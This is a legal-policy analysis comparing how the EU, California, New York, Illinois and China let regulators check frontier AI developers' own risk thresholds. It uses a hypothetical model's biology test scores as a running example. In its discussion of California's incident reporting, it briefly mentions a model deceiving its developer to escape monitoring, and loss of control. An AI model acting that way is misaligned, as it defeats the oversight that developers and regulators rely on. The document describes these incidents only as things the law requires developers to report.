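| Require measures to reduce risk (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level |
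| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Order urgent interim measures (2026 regulation) | There is a risk of serious damage and, at first sight, an infringement |
| Fine the developer (Article 101) | The developer broke the rules, or refused information, access or a required measure, intentionally or negligently |

Information requests are the easiest to use, because the Commission does not need to suspect a breach. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. For instance, it could ask Model A's maker why the firm chose a margin of 5 points.

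The AI Office must consult the AI Board before evaluating a model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office to investigate systemic risks even if the developer has answered every question and appears to comply. An alert from the scientific panel can prompt an investigation but is not required.

For such an evaluation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to the model's source code, its weights (the trained parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts it. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. It may appoint outside experts, after checking their ties to AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

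Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission "request" measures that may follow an evaluation, but a developer that does not comply can be fined. The article does not require an evaluation before the Commission asks a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In practice the Commission would probably want one, since it would have to defend such a severe measure as necessary.

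Article 93 lets the Commission require compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which apply to all general-purpose models, but it does not mention Article 55. The Commission therefore has no express power to demand stricter tiers from a developer whose tiers it thinks are too lax. It would have to show that a particular model is a serious concern, or seek a fine for breaching Article 55.

Before the Commission requires anything of a developer, the AI Office can hold a formal discussion with it, called a structured dialogue. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by changing their conduct, without a formal finding against them.

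The regulation on procedure entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It adds urgent interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market before the Commission opens proceedings for a fine. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act mention no interim measures, so a developer might argue in court that the Commission cannot give itself this power in a procedural regulation.

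The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million on every ground, although Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and commitments made under the code.

### The developer's rights

Article 94 of the AI Act gives developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases, it can act first and hear the company afterwards. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) describes these rights as a safeguard where the AI Act's own rules are not enough.

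Developers have more detailed rights when they face a fine. The Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer receives the documents that the findings mention, with secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, except for internal documents and certain other confidential papers. The Commission generally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, but steps in its investigation restart that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

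The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but it can only annul a designation or an order to withdraw a model.

### How far this amounts to an override

The Commission can override a developer's decision to keep a model on the market. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, it can act without showing that the developer broke its own framework or misread its own tiers, even if the model passed every test the developer set.

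The Commission has less power over the risk threshold itself. It can call a tier inappropriate, seek a fine, or accept a stricter limit as part of a binding commitment, but no article lets it write a new tier into the framework. Even if it restricts one model, the developer could apply the same tier to a later model, and the Commission would have to build a new case.

Developers know what their models can do, which is a good reason to let them draft the tiers. But engineers at an AI company have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept. The code leaves the developer to judge both what a model can do and how much danger is acceptable, subject to challenge.

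### Model A under the code

Suppose Model A's maker has signed the code. It notifies the Commission before training, completes its framework within four weeks and tests the finished model with outside evaluators. The graduates score 42%, below the maker's limit of 45%, and the maker finds the other risks acceptable too. It releases the model and sends the report to the AI Office the same day.

The AI Office reads the report and suspects that the testers did not draw out the model's full abilities. It requests the test transcripts, consults the AI Board and appoints experts to repeat the study with better prompts and tools. This time the graduates complete 58% of the steps. That is above the maker's own 50% tier, and the code requires testing to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, so the Commission has a strong case for serious concern. The maker could offer better filters,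 which the Commission could make binding. If the maker refused, the Commission could require the filters or restrict the model until they were in place.

The developer's good faith would not prevent any of this, but the Commission would have to show intent or negligence to impose a fine under Article 55. A careful developer that made an honest mistake could therefore lose access to the EU market without being fined. If it knowingly ignored an order to withdraw the model, the Commission could fine it.

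The outcome is less certain if the experts repeat the study and also get 42%. The AI Office might still believe that a 50% tier is far too high for help with a pathogen, but it would have no testing error or official limit to cite. The Commission would have to argue that 42% is a serious concern, and the maker could reply that the Commission had endorsed a code under which developers choose their own criteria.

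## California: the developer writes its own risk thresholds

In California, as in the EU, the developer sets the risk threshold and judges whether its model has crossed it. But no California official can reject either decision under SB 53. The law instead makes the developer publish its rules and follow them.

The Legislature itself set the coverage thresholds. A firm becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so Model A's maker has that status from the first day of training. The firm doesn't have to notify the state.

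Section 22757.12(a)(2) of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and allows it to use several tiers. The law sets no risk threshold of its own and has no test of whether the developer's threshold is strict enough.

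### What the definition of catastrophic risk settles

The definition of catastrophic risk sets the scale of harm a framework must address, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, and the kinds of incident it must cover. A framework that dealt only with biological weapons would probably not comply.

The definition covers only harm from a "single incident", so if a group used a model in two separate attacks that killed 30 people each, neither would count. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, contains a July 2025 draft that also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", which could have allowed the two attacks to be counted together. That draft also covered models that merely assist in a cyberattack. Under the final wording, the model must act without meaningful human oversight,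 so an attack on a power grid that criminals closely supervised would normally fall outside the definition, even if it caused $2 billion in damage.

The law also excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is also an AI model of this kind. A developer can therefore disregard help that a textbook already gives. This fits the advice of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom commissioned in 2024, to concentrate on "marginal risk", the risk that models add to what earlier technologies made possible. The committee's analysis contrasts a search engine, which can direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model, which can combine that information and guide the person through making one. The developer has to judge where its own model falls between the two.

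The definition requires a risk to be "foreseeable and material" but sets no minimum probability. One developer could treat a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 as material, while another could start at 1 in 50. The definition also doesn't link deaths to test results, so it gives no basis for choosing the 50% tier from the EU example over 20% or 80%.

The law may rule out some extreme thresholds. Suppose a developer's lowest tier started at models that could help kill 10,000 people. It would miss models that could help kill 100, even though the law counts that many deaths as a catastrophe. The Attorney General could argue that the framework was not a "compliant document". The developer would reply that the law requires it only to describe the thresholds it uses, and the wording partly supports that reply.

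### The framework and the reports

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Besides thresholds, the framework describes the developer's approach to matters such as safeguards, outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models, incident response and risks from the developer's own use of its models. Singer, a lead writer of the California Report, and Phillips-Robins explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025) that the law specifies no standards or methods but holds the company to whatever it has laid out.

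The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so it can leave the text unchanged. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The law doesn't require publication before the change takes effect, so a developer could apparently raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. Under the EU code, a developer must give the AI Office the changed framework within five business days.

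The transparency report makes it harder for a developer to hide a secret change to its risk thresholds. Every frontier developer must publish one by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, but contains little about danger. A large frontier developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part and what else it did to follow its framework. If it had secretly changed a threshold, it would have to word that summary carefully to avoid misleading readers.

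California's officials get the same summaries as the public, without the full evaluation results that the AI Office receives.

A model that only the developer's staff use needs no transparency report, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to third parties. The developer must instead send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 gives the office no power to order a change in response to them.

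Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins warn that this high bar, while reducing the burden on companies, may leave governments with less information for preventing later harm.

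### Penalties for breaking one's own framework

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and are capped at $1 million per violation. Because the law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, company policy becomes a legal duty. If a developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release, then skips the test to meet a launch date, the Attorney General can sue even if the model turns out to be harmless.

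If the framework had promised outside tests "where appropriate", the same case would be much harder to win. Developers therefore have a reason to write vaguely, especially about anything that might delay a release.

The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.4% of the cost of training Model A. On the earlier assumptions, training takes 100,000 chips about 56 days, or 134 million chip-hours, which costs about $270 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The law has no rule for counting violations, so a court would have to decide whether five skipped tests were one violation or five.

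The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must still report incidents, publish a basic report and avoid false statements, but it faces no penalty under this clause for failing to do so.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If an executive who hadn't looked at the test results sincerely announced that Model A could not help anyone make a pathogen, the statement would be in good faith but probably not reasonable. The exception covers only statements, so a developer that misreads its own framework and omits a required test has still broken the law, although an honest mistake might lead to a smaller penalty.

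SB 53 does not let officials substitute a different threshold, order further tests or stop a release. It provides for injunctions only to protect employees from retaliation, but it leaves other laws in force. In November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI, seeking an injunction under unfair competition and public nuisance law, according to the caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

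### Redactions and whistleblowers

The law relies on disclosure, but a developer can redact a published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

The developer makes the first decision about what to redact. For example, it could remove the exact score that triggers its biology threshold, arguing that the number would help an attacker choose a model. That might be true, but outsiders could then no longer check whether the model had crossed the threshold. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to send the state an unredacted copy.

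The law also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

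An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report contributed to it. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can also award attorney's fees to an employee who wins.

The whistleblower protection covers reports of danger as well as lawbreaking, so an employee who thinks Model A's threshold is recklessly high can report that to the Attorney General even if the company has followed its framework. Under SB 53, however, the Attorney General could do little with the report except pass it to the Legislature, the Governor or other authorities. Outside testers have weaker protection because legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions late in the process.

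### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 the Legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, also by state senator Scott Wiener, but Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have applied to models that used 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required developers to be able to shut their models down, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. It would also have let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a developer.

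Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was narrower from the start, and it lost more powers between July and September 2025. Legislators made the cuts to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can change the coverage line | Board of Frontier Models | Attorney General, from 2027 | Legislature |
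| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audit | Yes | Every year from 2030 | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's training compute cost, 30% for repeat offences | $10,000 to $10 million, by seriousness | $1 million per violation |

At Model A's assumed training cost of $270 million, SB 1047's caps would have been $27 million and $81 million. SB 53's July draft reserved its $10 million cap for developers that repeatedly and knowingly created a serious danger. It capped the fine for a knowing violation that endangered nobody at $100,000, so the final law's cap is higher for ordinary violations.

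Even the July draft of SB 53 would not have let the state write a developer's risk threshold. It would have let the Attorney General write regulations, but only about which developers the law covered, and adding smaller developers or those well behind the frontier would have required the Legislature's permission. Yearly advice from the Department of Technology later replaced this power.

The July draft would have required developers to tell the state much more about how they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. They would have had to describe their thresholds "in specific detail", including what they would do when a model reached each one. When a model first reached a threshold, the developer would have had 15 days to report it to the Attorney General. The developer would also have had to state in its transparency report whether the model had crossed a threshold and explain the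 decision to release it. The enacted law requires only summaries of the assessments and their results.

The auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially complied with its own rules, and would also have identified any rules too vague to check. The Attorney General would have received a summary within 30 days. The audits were to start in 2030 to give the new market for AI auditors time to grow.

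SB 53 as enacted lets developers choose whether to use outside evaluators and requires them only to disclose how far they do. Newsom has since signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

### The case for relying on disclosure

The California Report starts from the fact that developers know the most about their models. It compares developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. If AI developers must publish their risk assessments, legislators can base later rules on evidence, and companies may compete to look safer than their rivals. When Newsom signed SB 53, the three academics and policy experts who led the report said the law moved California towards their principle of "trust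 but verify" (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

The law requires less verification than the report recommended. The report, as quoted in the July analysis, calls outside risk assessment "essential" because developers alone cannot fully understand such a new and complex technology.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, but his reasons changed less than those decisions might suggest. In his veto message, he objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it might hold back innovation. He also called for rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold, so his first objection also applies to it, but its duties are much lighter and the information it produces could supply some of that evidence. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he emphasised the state's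 ability to monitor, evaluate and respond to critical safety incidents.

Wiener said the law adds "commonsense guardrails" while still supporting innovation, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. In a press release on the California State Senate website, he noted that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary safety commitments. A company that intended to keep such commitments has to do little more under a law that holds it to its own policies. Anthropic supported the bill partly because, as it told the committee, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes without a legal requirement. That argument isn't wrong just because Anthropic also had a commercial interest in binding its rivals to practices it already followed.

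Several trade associations still thought the law too strict. They argued that a $1 million penalty was excessive for a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also objected to the revenue threshold, since a small company can build a dangerous model. The California Report had likewise cautioned against thresholds based on developer size.

### Complying with a weak threshold

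Other critics object that a developer can write a lax threshold and obey it. Under SB 53, a company could state that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI calls the law a good first step for California but thinks it is far too weak for the whole country. The September committee analysis supports ARI's reading. It describes a bill that "does not prescribe any particular standards" and makes developers explain "whether and how" they manage these risks.

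As ARI also notes, SB 53 itself does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use, but the company's own framework can create that duty. If Model A's maker has promised to restrict any model that crosses its threshold, it must do so or risk a penalty. It could instead weaken the promise first, as long as it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

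Defenders of the law reply that nobody yet knows the right threshold. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behaviour and that the law's disclosures will help legislators write better rules later. If the Legislature had set a number in 2025, it might have been out of date by late 2026. Publication also puts pressure on a company with weak rules, because customers, journalists and rival developers can compare its framework with others. Because SB 53 preserves other legal duties, someone injured by a model might cite a careless threshold as evidence in a lawsuit.

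This is a good reason to keep test scores out of a statute, but not to drop the audit, because the auditor would have checked each developer against its own rules and needed no agreed threshold. The shortage of qualified auditors was a better reason, but the draft had already allowed four years to address it. Public criticism works only if the published thresholds are specific enough to criticise, and the final law removed the requirement for specific detail. SB 53 is therefore much better at catching a developer that breaks a clear commitment than one that makes a weak or vague commitment.

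### Models A and B in California

Suppose Model A's maker uses the same 50% tier and 45% limit as in the EU example, and biology graduates again score 42%. The maker publishes a summary of the result and releases the model. It has complied with SB 53, provided it tested the model as its framework requires.

A university team then repeats the study with better prompts, and its graduates score 58%. In the EU, the Commission could act on such a result. In California, if the maker's framework commits it to reassess a model when strong new evidence appears, the Attorney General can seek to penalize the maker for ignoring the study. Without that commitment, the maker can leave Model A on sale unchanged. It could not keep telling the public that the model was below the tier without considering the new study, because that statement might no longer be reasonable. But it could raise the tier to 65%,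 publish a justification and truthfully report that Model A was below it.

Model B is below the coverage line, so its maker doesn't need a framework or transparency report. The maker's staff have only California's general whistleblower protections, not the new ones in the law. If researchers found that Model B matched the leading models at cyberattacks, the Legislature would have to change the law to cover it, because no California official can designate a model the way the Commission can in the EU.

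Further training could bring the maker under the law sooner. If it started the extra reinforcement learning described earlier, it would become a large frontier developer and have to publish a framework. It could write the risk thresholds in that framework after seeing how the original Model B had performed.

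## New York: California's rules with an office that can add to them

From 1 January 2027, large developers in New York will write their own risk thresholds and judge their own models, as they already do in California. But New York will also have a regulator that can make rules under the law, and the statute leaves some doubt about how far those rules can go.

The Legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. In the negotiations that followed, Governor Hochul first offered a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She signed the Legislature's bill, S6953-B, on 19 December 2025, and lawmakers then passed the agreed rewrite, S8828, as a separate act. New York governors often negotiate changes to bills through such "chapter amendments", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law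 After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

### The December text: a ban that a court could enforce

The December text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), banned large developers from using or releasing any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

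The developer would have judged the risk first, but its opinion would not have been final. The ban's text is not limited to models that the developer itself found unreasonably risky, although MultiState describes it that way. The Attorney General could have sued over a model that its maker sincerely thought safe and asked for an injunction, and a judge would then have decided whether the risk was unreasonable.

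In the earlier example, Model A's maker measures a score of 42%, below its own limit, and a university team later measures 58%. The Attorney General could have argued that 58% was too dangerous regardless of where the maker had set its tier. She might well have lost, because she would have had to prove a risk of mass casualties before any had occurred. The text also counted harm done by a terrorist only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor and the developer could have foreseen the harm and reasonably prevented it.

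New York officials would have had better evidence than California's. They could have read the developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests.

As introduced, the bill required an outside audit, with yearly reports to the Attorney General. Lawmakers removed that requirement before the June vote after concerns about its cost and effectiveness, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). The December text required only a yearly review by the developer itself, although Cooley's comparison of the two versions describes an outside audit. So even before Hochul began negotiating, the bill left developers to check their own compliance unless the state investigated.

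### The March text: penalties for breaking one's own rules

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the replacement that Hochul signed in March, dropped the ban and adopted California's framework duties and its definition of catastrophic risk. A judge hearing a case under the March text will ask whether Model A's maker published the required documents, told the truth, reported incidents and followed its own framework, not whether the model is too dangerous to sell.

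| | December 2025 text | March 2026 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and spent over $100 million on training compute | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had group revenue above $500 million |
| Limit on release | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Whatever the developer's framework promises |
| State access to safety documents | Nearly complete, on request | The published version, unless the office makes a rule |
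| Injunctions under the act | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The switch from spending to revenue favours young companies with rich investors. Suppose Model A's maker were a start-up that had spent $270 million on training but earned only $50 million. It would have been a large developer under the December text. Under the March text, as in California, it would have only the lighter duties, which the Attorney General's penalty clause doesn't cover. City & State notes that a spending test would also have applied to Chinese developers, which tend to have lower revenues. The March text also dropped a rule that covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model.

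The sponsors won some stricter wording than California's. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" its thresholds and other matters, while a Californian one must describe how the developer "approaches" them. A company that said it did essentially nothing about catastrophic risk would find it harder to claim that its framework complied in New York.

The March text leaves other laws in place, and injunctions may still be possible under them. New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General seek a court order against a business that repeatedly acts illegally. A developer that kept breaking its own framework might face such an order, but the order would only require it to follow that framework, however lax.

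### Registration and 72-hour reports

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the new office's costs. The statement lists the company's name, offices, contacts and main owners (for a private company, anyone with a stake of 5% or more). The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

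Registration is not a safety licence, because the act sets no standard that a model must meet first and gives the office no express power to refuse or revoke a registration. The specific penalty for operating without registration is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any unpaid fees.

Registration gives New York a larger part than California has in deciding which firms its law covers. In California, covered firms don't have to identify themselves to the state. New York's office will publish a list of registered firms, so a rival or a journalist can notice who is missing. The office can also fine an unregistered firm after a hearing, without suing first, but it must find that the firm was a large frontier developer. No Californian agency has an equivalent power under SB 53.

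Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours of determining, or learning enough to reasonably believe, that one has occurred. California allows 15 days. The March text kept the December text's deadline but narrowed the list of incidents. The December text would have required a report if thieves copied Model A's weights and the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The March text requires one only if the theft leads to death or injury. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) credits industry leaders with softening the wording so that only more egregious acts are reportable.

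A developer also needs the office's approval to send summaries of risks from internal use of its models less often than every three months. In California, the developer can choose any reasonable schedule.

### How far the rulemaking power goes

Section 1429 of the act authorises the office to "adopt rules and regulations to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office may also "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would help safety and transparency. The section's examples are information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frameworks to the office. Cooley calls this authority broad and notes that California's law has nothing similar.

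Could the office use its rulemaking power to set a risk threshold, such as a rule that no developer may release a model that helps biology graduates complete more than 30% of the steps to a known pathogen? The office would rely on the first sentence of section 1429. It could argue that a duty to describe thresholds and safeguards means little without a minimum standard, and cite the act's statement of intent, which refers to developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. The Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, has experience writing demanding rules. Its 2017 cybersecurity regulation requires banks and insurers to adopt particular protections, such as multi-factor authentication.

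The case against the 30% rule is stronger, and a court would probably strike it down. The act requires a developer to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so a rule that fixed the number would replace that provision, not implement it. The second sentence mentions only information. If the first already allowed any rule that made models safer, legislators would hardly have needed to add that the office may consider more reporting. They had also just repealed a ban on unreasonably risky releases. New York's courts are wary of agencies making policy choices that belong to the Legislature. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a public health council's limits on indoor smoking for that reason, even though the council had a wide mandate.

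A rule demanding evidence would have a much better chance. The office could require Model A's maker to send its unredacted framework, explain why it chose a 50% tier with a 5-point margin, and attach the results of its biology study. All of this is information, and the examples in section 1429 are expressly not exhaustive. The developer's right to redact applies to documents it publishes, so that right wouldn't obviously cover a confidential submission.

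Section 1428, on registration, may give the office another way to get the evidence. Under it, the disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office". If the office treated an incomplete statement as if it had not been filed, a developer would have to supply the evidence to operate lawfully in New York. A developer could reply that the office may ask only for facts like the names, addresses, owners and contacts that the section goes on to list.

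A developer's lawyers could also use the wording of section 1429 to contest the office's demands. The office may "consider" extra requirements, which is an odd way to grant a power to impose them. "Sharing plans and protocols" could mean handing over safety plans or drawing up plans for sharing information after an incident. These points might narrow a particular demand, but they seem too weak to defeat every demand for evidence, because the section's first sentence lets the office adopt rules and the second would make little sense if the office could never add a reporting requirement.

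As a middle course between setting a threshold and collecting evidence, the office could define what "in detail" means. It might require firms to name a test, a score and the action that follows for each threshold. Model A's maker could still choose a tier of 65%, but it could no longer promise only to apply safeguards "where appropriate". The office might also require firms to give notice before a threshold change takes effect, which would prevent the last-minute changes that California seems to allow. A framework that ignored a valid rule might not be a "compliant document", and the Attorney General could then seek a penalty.

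If the office concluded from the evidence that a 50% tier was reckless, it could refer the matter to the Attorney General or recommend a change to the law in its annual reports, which begin in January 2028. It could not order the maker to lower the tier or withdraw Model A.

### Preparations for January 2027

The office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, joined as deputy director in September 2026 from the AI security company Theta Lake (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers have until 1 January to register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a spokesperson would not specify what action the state would take against firms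 that do not register.

On the same day, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at SUNY Binghamton, a public university, with $55 million in donations and capital funding. The center is meant to test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. PYMNTS's *New York Launches AI Safety Center Ahead of RAISE Act Deadline* (2026) describes the launch as building independent technical expertise, which a young office needs. But the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to let the center test their models, so it may need their consent.

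On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, will lead it, and hiring was still under way, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

There is no public sign that DIGIT has proposed any rules. New York normally gives the public about two months to comment on a proposal, so the act will probably take effect before any section 1429 rules are in place, unless the office uses an emergency procedure.

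Hochul has raised the possibility of further safeguards, such as a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. Spangler's article reports that the state could "investigate" such safeguards, but its summary line uses the word "require". A requirement would be hard to base on section 1429, because such a rule would govern how a developer builds its model rather than what the developer discloses.

### The sponsors' case and the objections

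State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, who sponsored the act, presented the compromise as a victory. Bores told City & State that it proved SB 53 was "merely a first step", and Gounardes pointed to an office with broader authority than California's. The office is the best part of their case because it can study the first frameworks and ask for what developers left out, while California's officials would have to wait for a new statute.

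The compromise still falls well short of what Bores first proposed. His memo on the original bill, as MultiState quotes it, demanded that AI companies have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The act requires only the plan and the disclosure. Bores's office argued that labour law already covers most of what the whistleblower section would have protected.

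In her approval message, quoted by Berman and Oberfield, Hochul objected that the December text imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". A developer would have struggled to predict which risks a judge would call unreasonable. But courts apply similar standards to the makers of cars and machinery, and the March text is no more specific about how much danger is acceptable, since it leaves each developer to decide.

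Companies also wanted uniform rules. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology industry, welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". Hochul praised the result as a "unified benchmark", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Every rule that DIGIT adds under section 1429 will make New York's requirements less like California's, but the extra cost need not be large if DIGIT asks for evidence developers already compile for the EU's AI Office.

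In late October 2026, Gounardes and Assembly member Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0, which would go much further than the original act. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years. DIGIT could limit the computing power these developers use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General could ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York. State-licensed examiners would check the companies' risk assessments. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as company researchers to evaluate the companies' claims critically.

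The bill is still a proposal. It gives some support to the narrow reading of section 1429, since its sponsors would have less reason to ask for these powers if they thought DIGIT already had them.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois has already enacted a law requiring independent audits of large AI developers, the first state to do so according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It uses the same coverage thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk as California and New York, and it too lets developers set their own risk thresholds.

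Registration and 72-hour incident reporting start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later. The state's emergency management agency receives the filings. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

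The developer chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can read unredacted documents. In its report, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and explain any material departure from the law's requirements, including the duty to follow the framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy too.

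An Illinois auditor could therefore catch Model A's maker skipping a test it had promised in its framework. But the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether a 50% tier is too high, and the auditor could not stop the release even if they thought it was.

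## China: the state clears a service before release

Chinese officials test a generative AI service before the public can use it, using pass marks set by the state, and can keep it offline until they are satisfied. But these tests mainly look for prohibited content in a model's output, and none of the pass marks concerns whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. Chinese developers set their own limits on those dangers and, unlike California, China does not require developers to publish them.

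### A trigger based on public influence

Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures applies to public services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. These duties don't depend on the model's size, so a small firm's chatbot may need clearance even though a huge model used only inside a laboratory does not.

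An April 2023 draft of the rule was broader and would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before offering a service to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

The Interim Measures don't define the phrase, which also appears in 2018 rules on internet services. Those rules apply it to forums, microblogs, chat rooms, short videos, livestreams and similar services, and to any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity. A chatbot that answers one user at a time fits this description loosely, but regulators generally treat it as covered.

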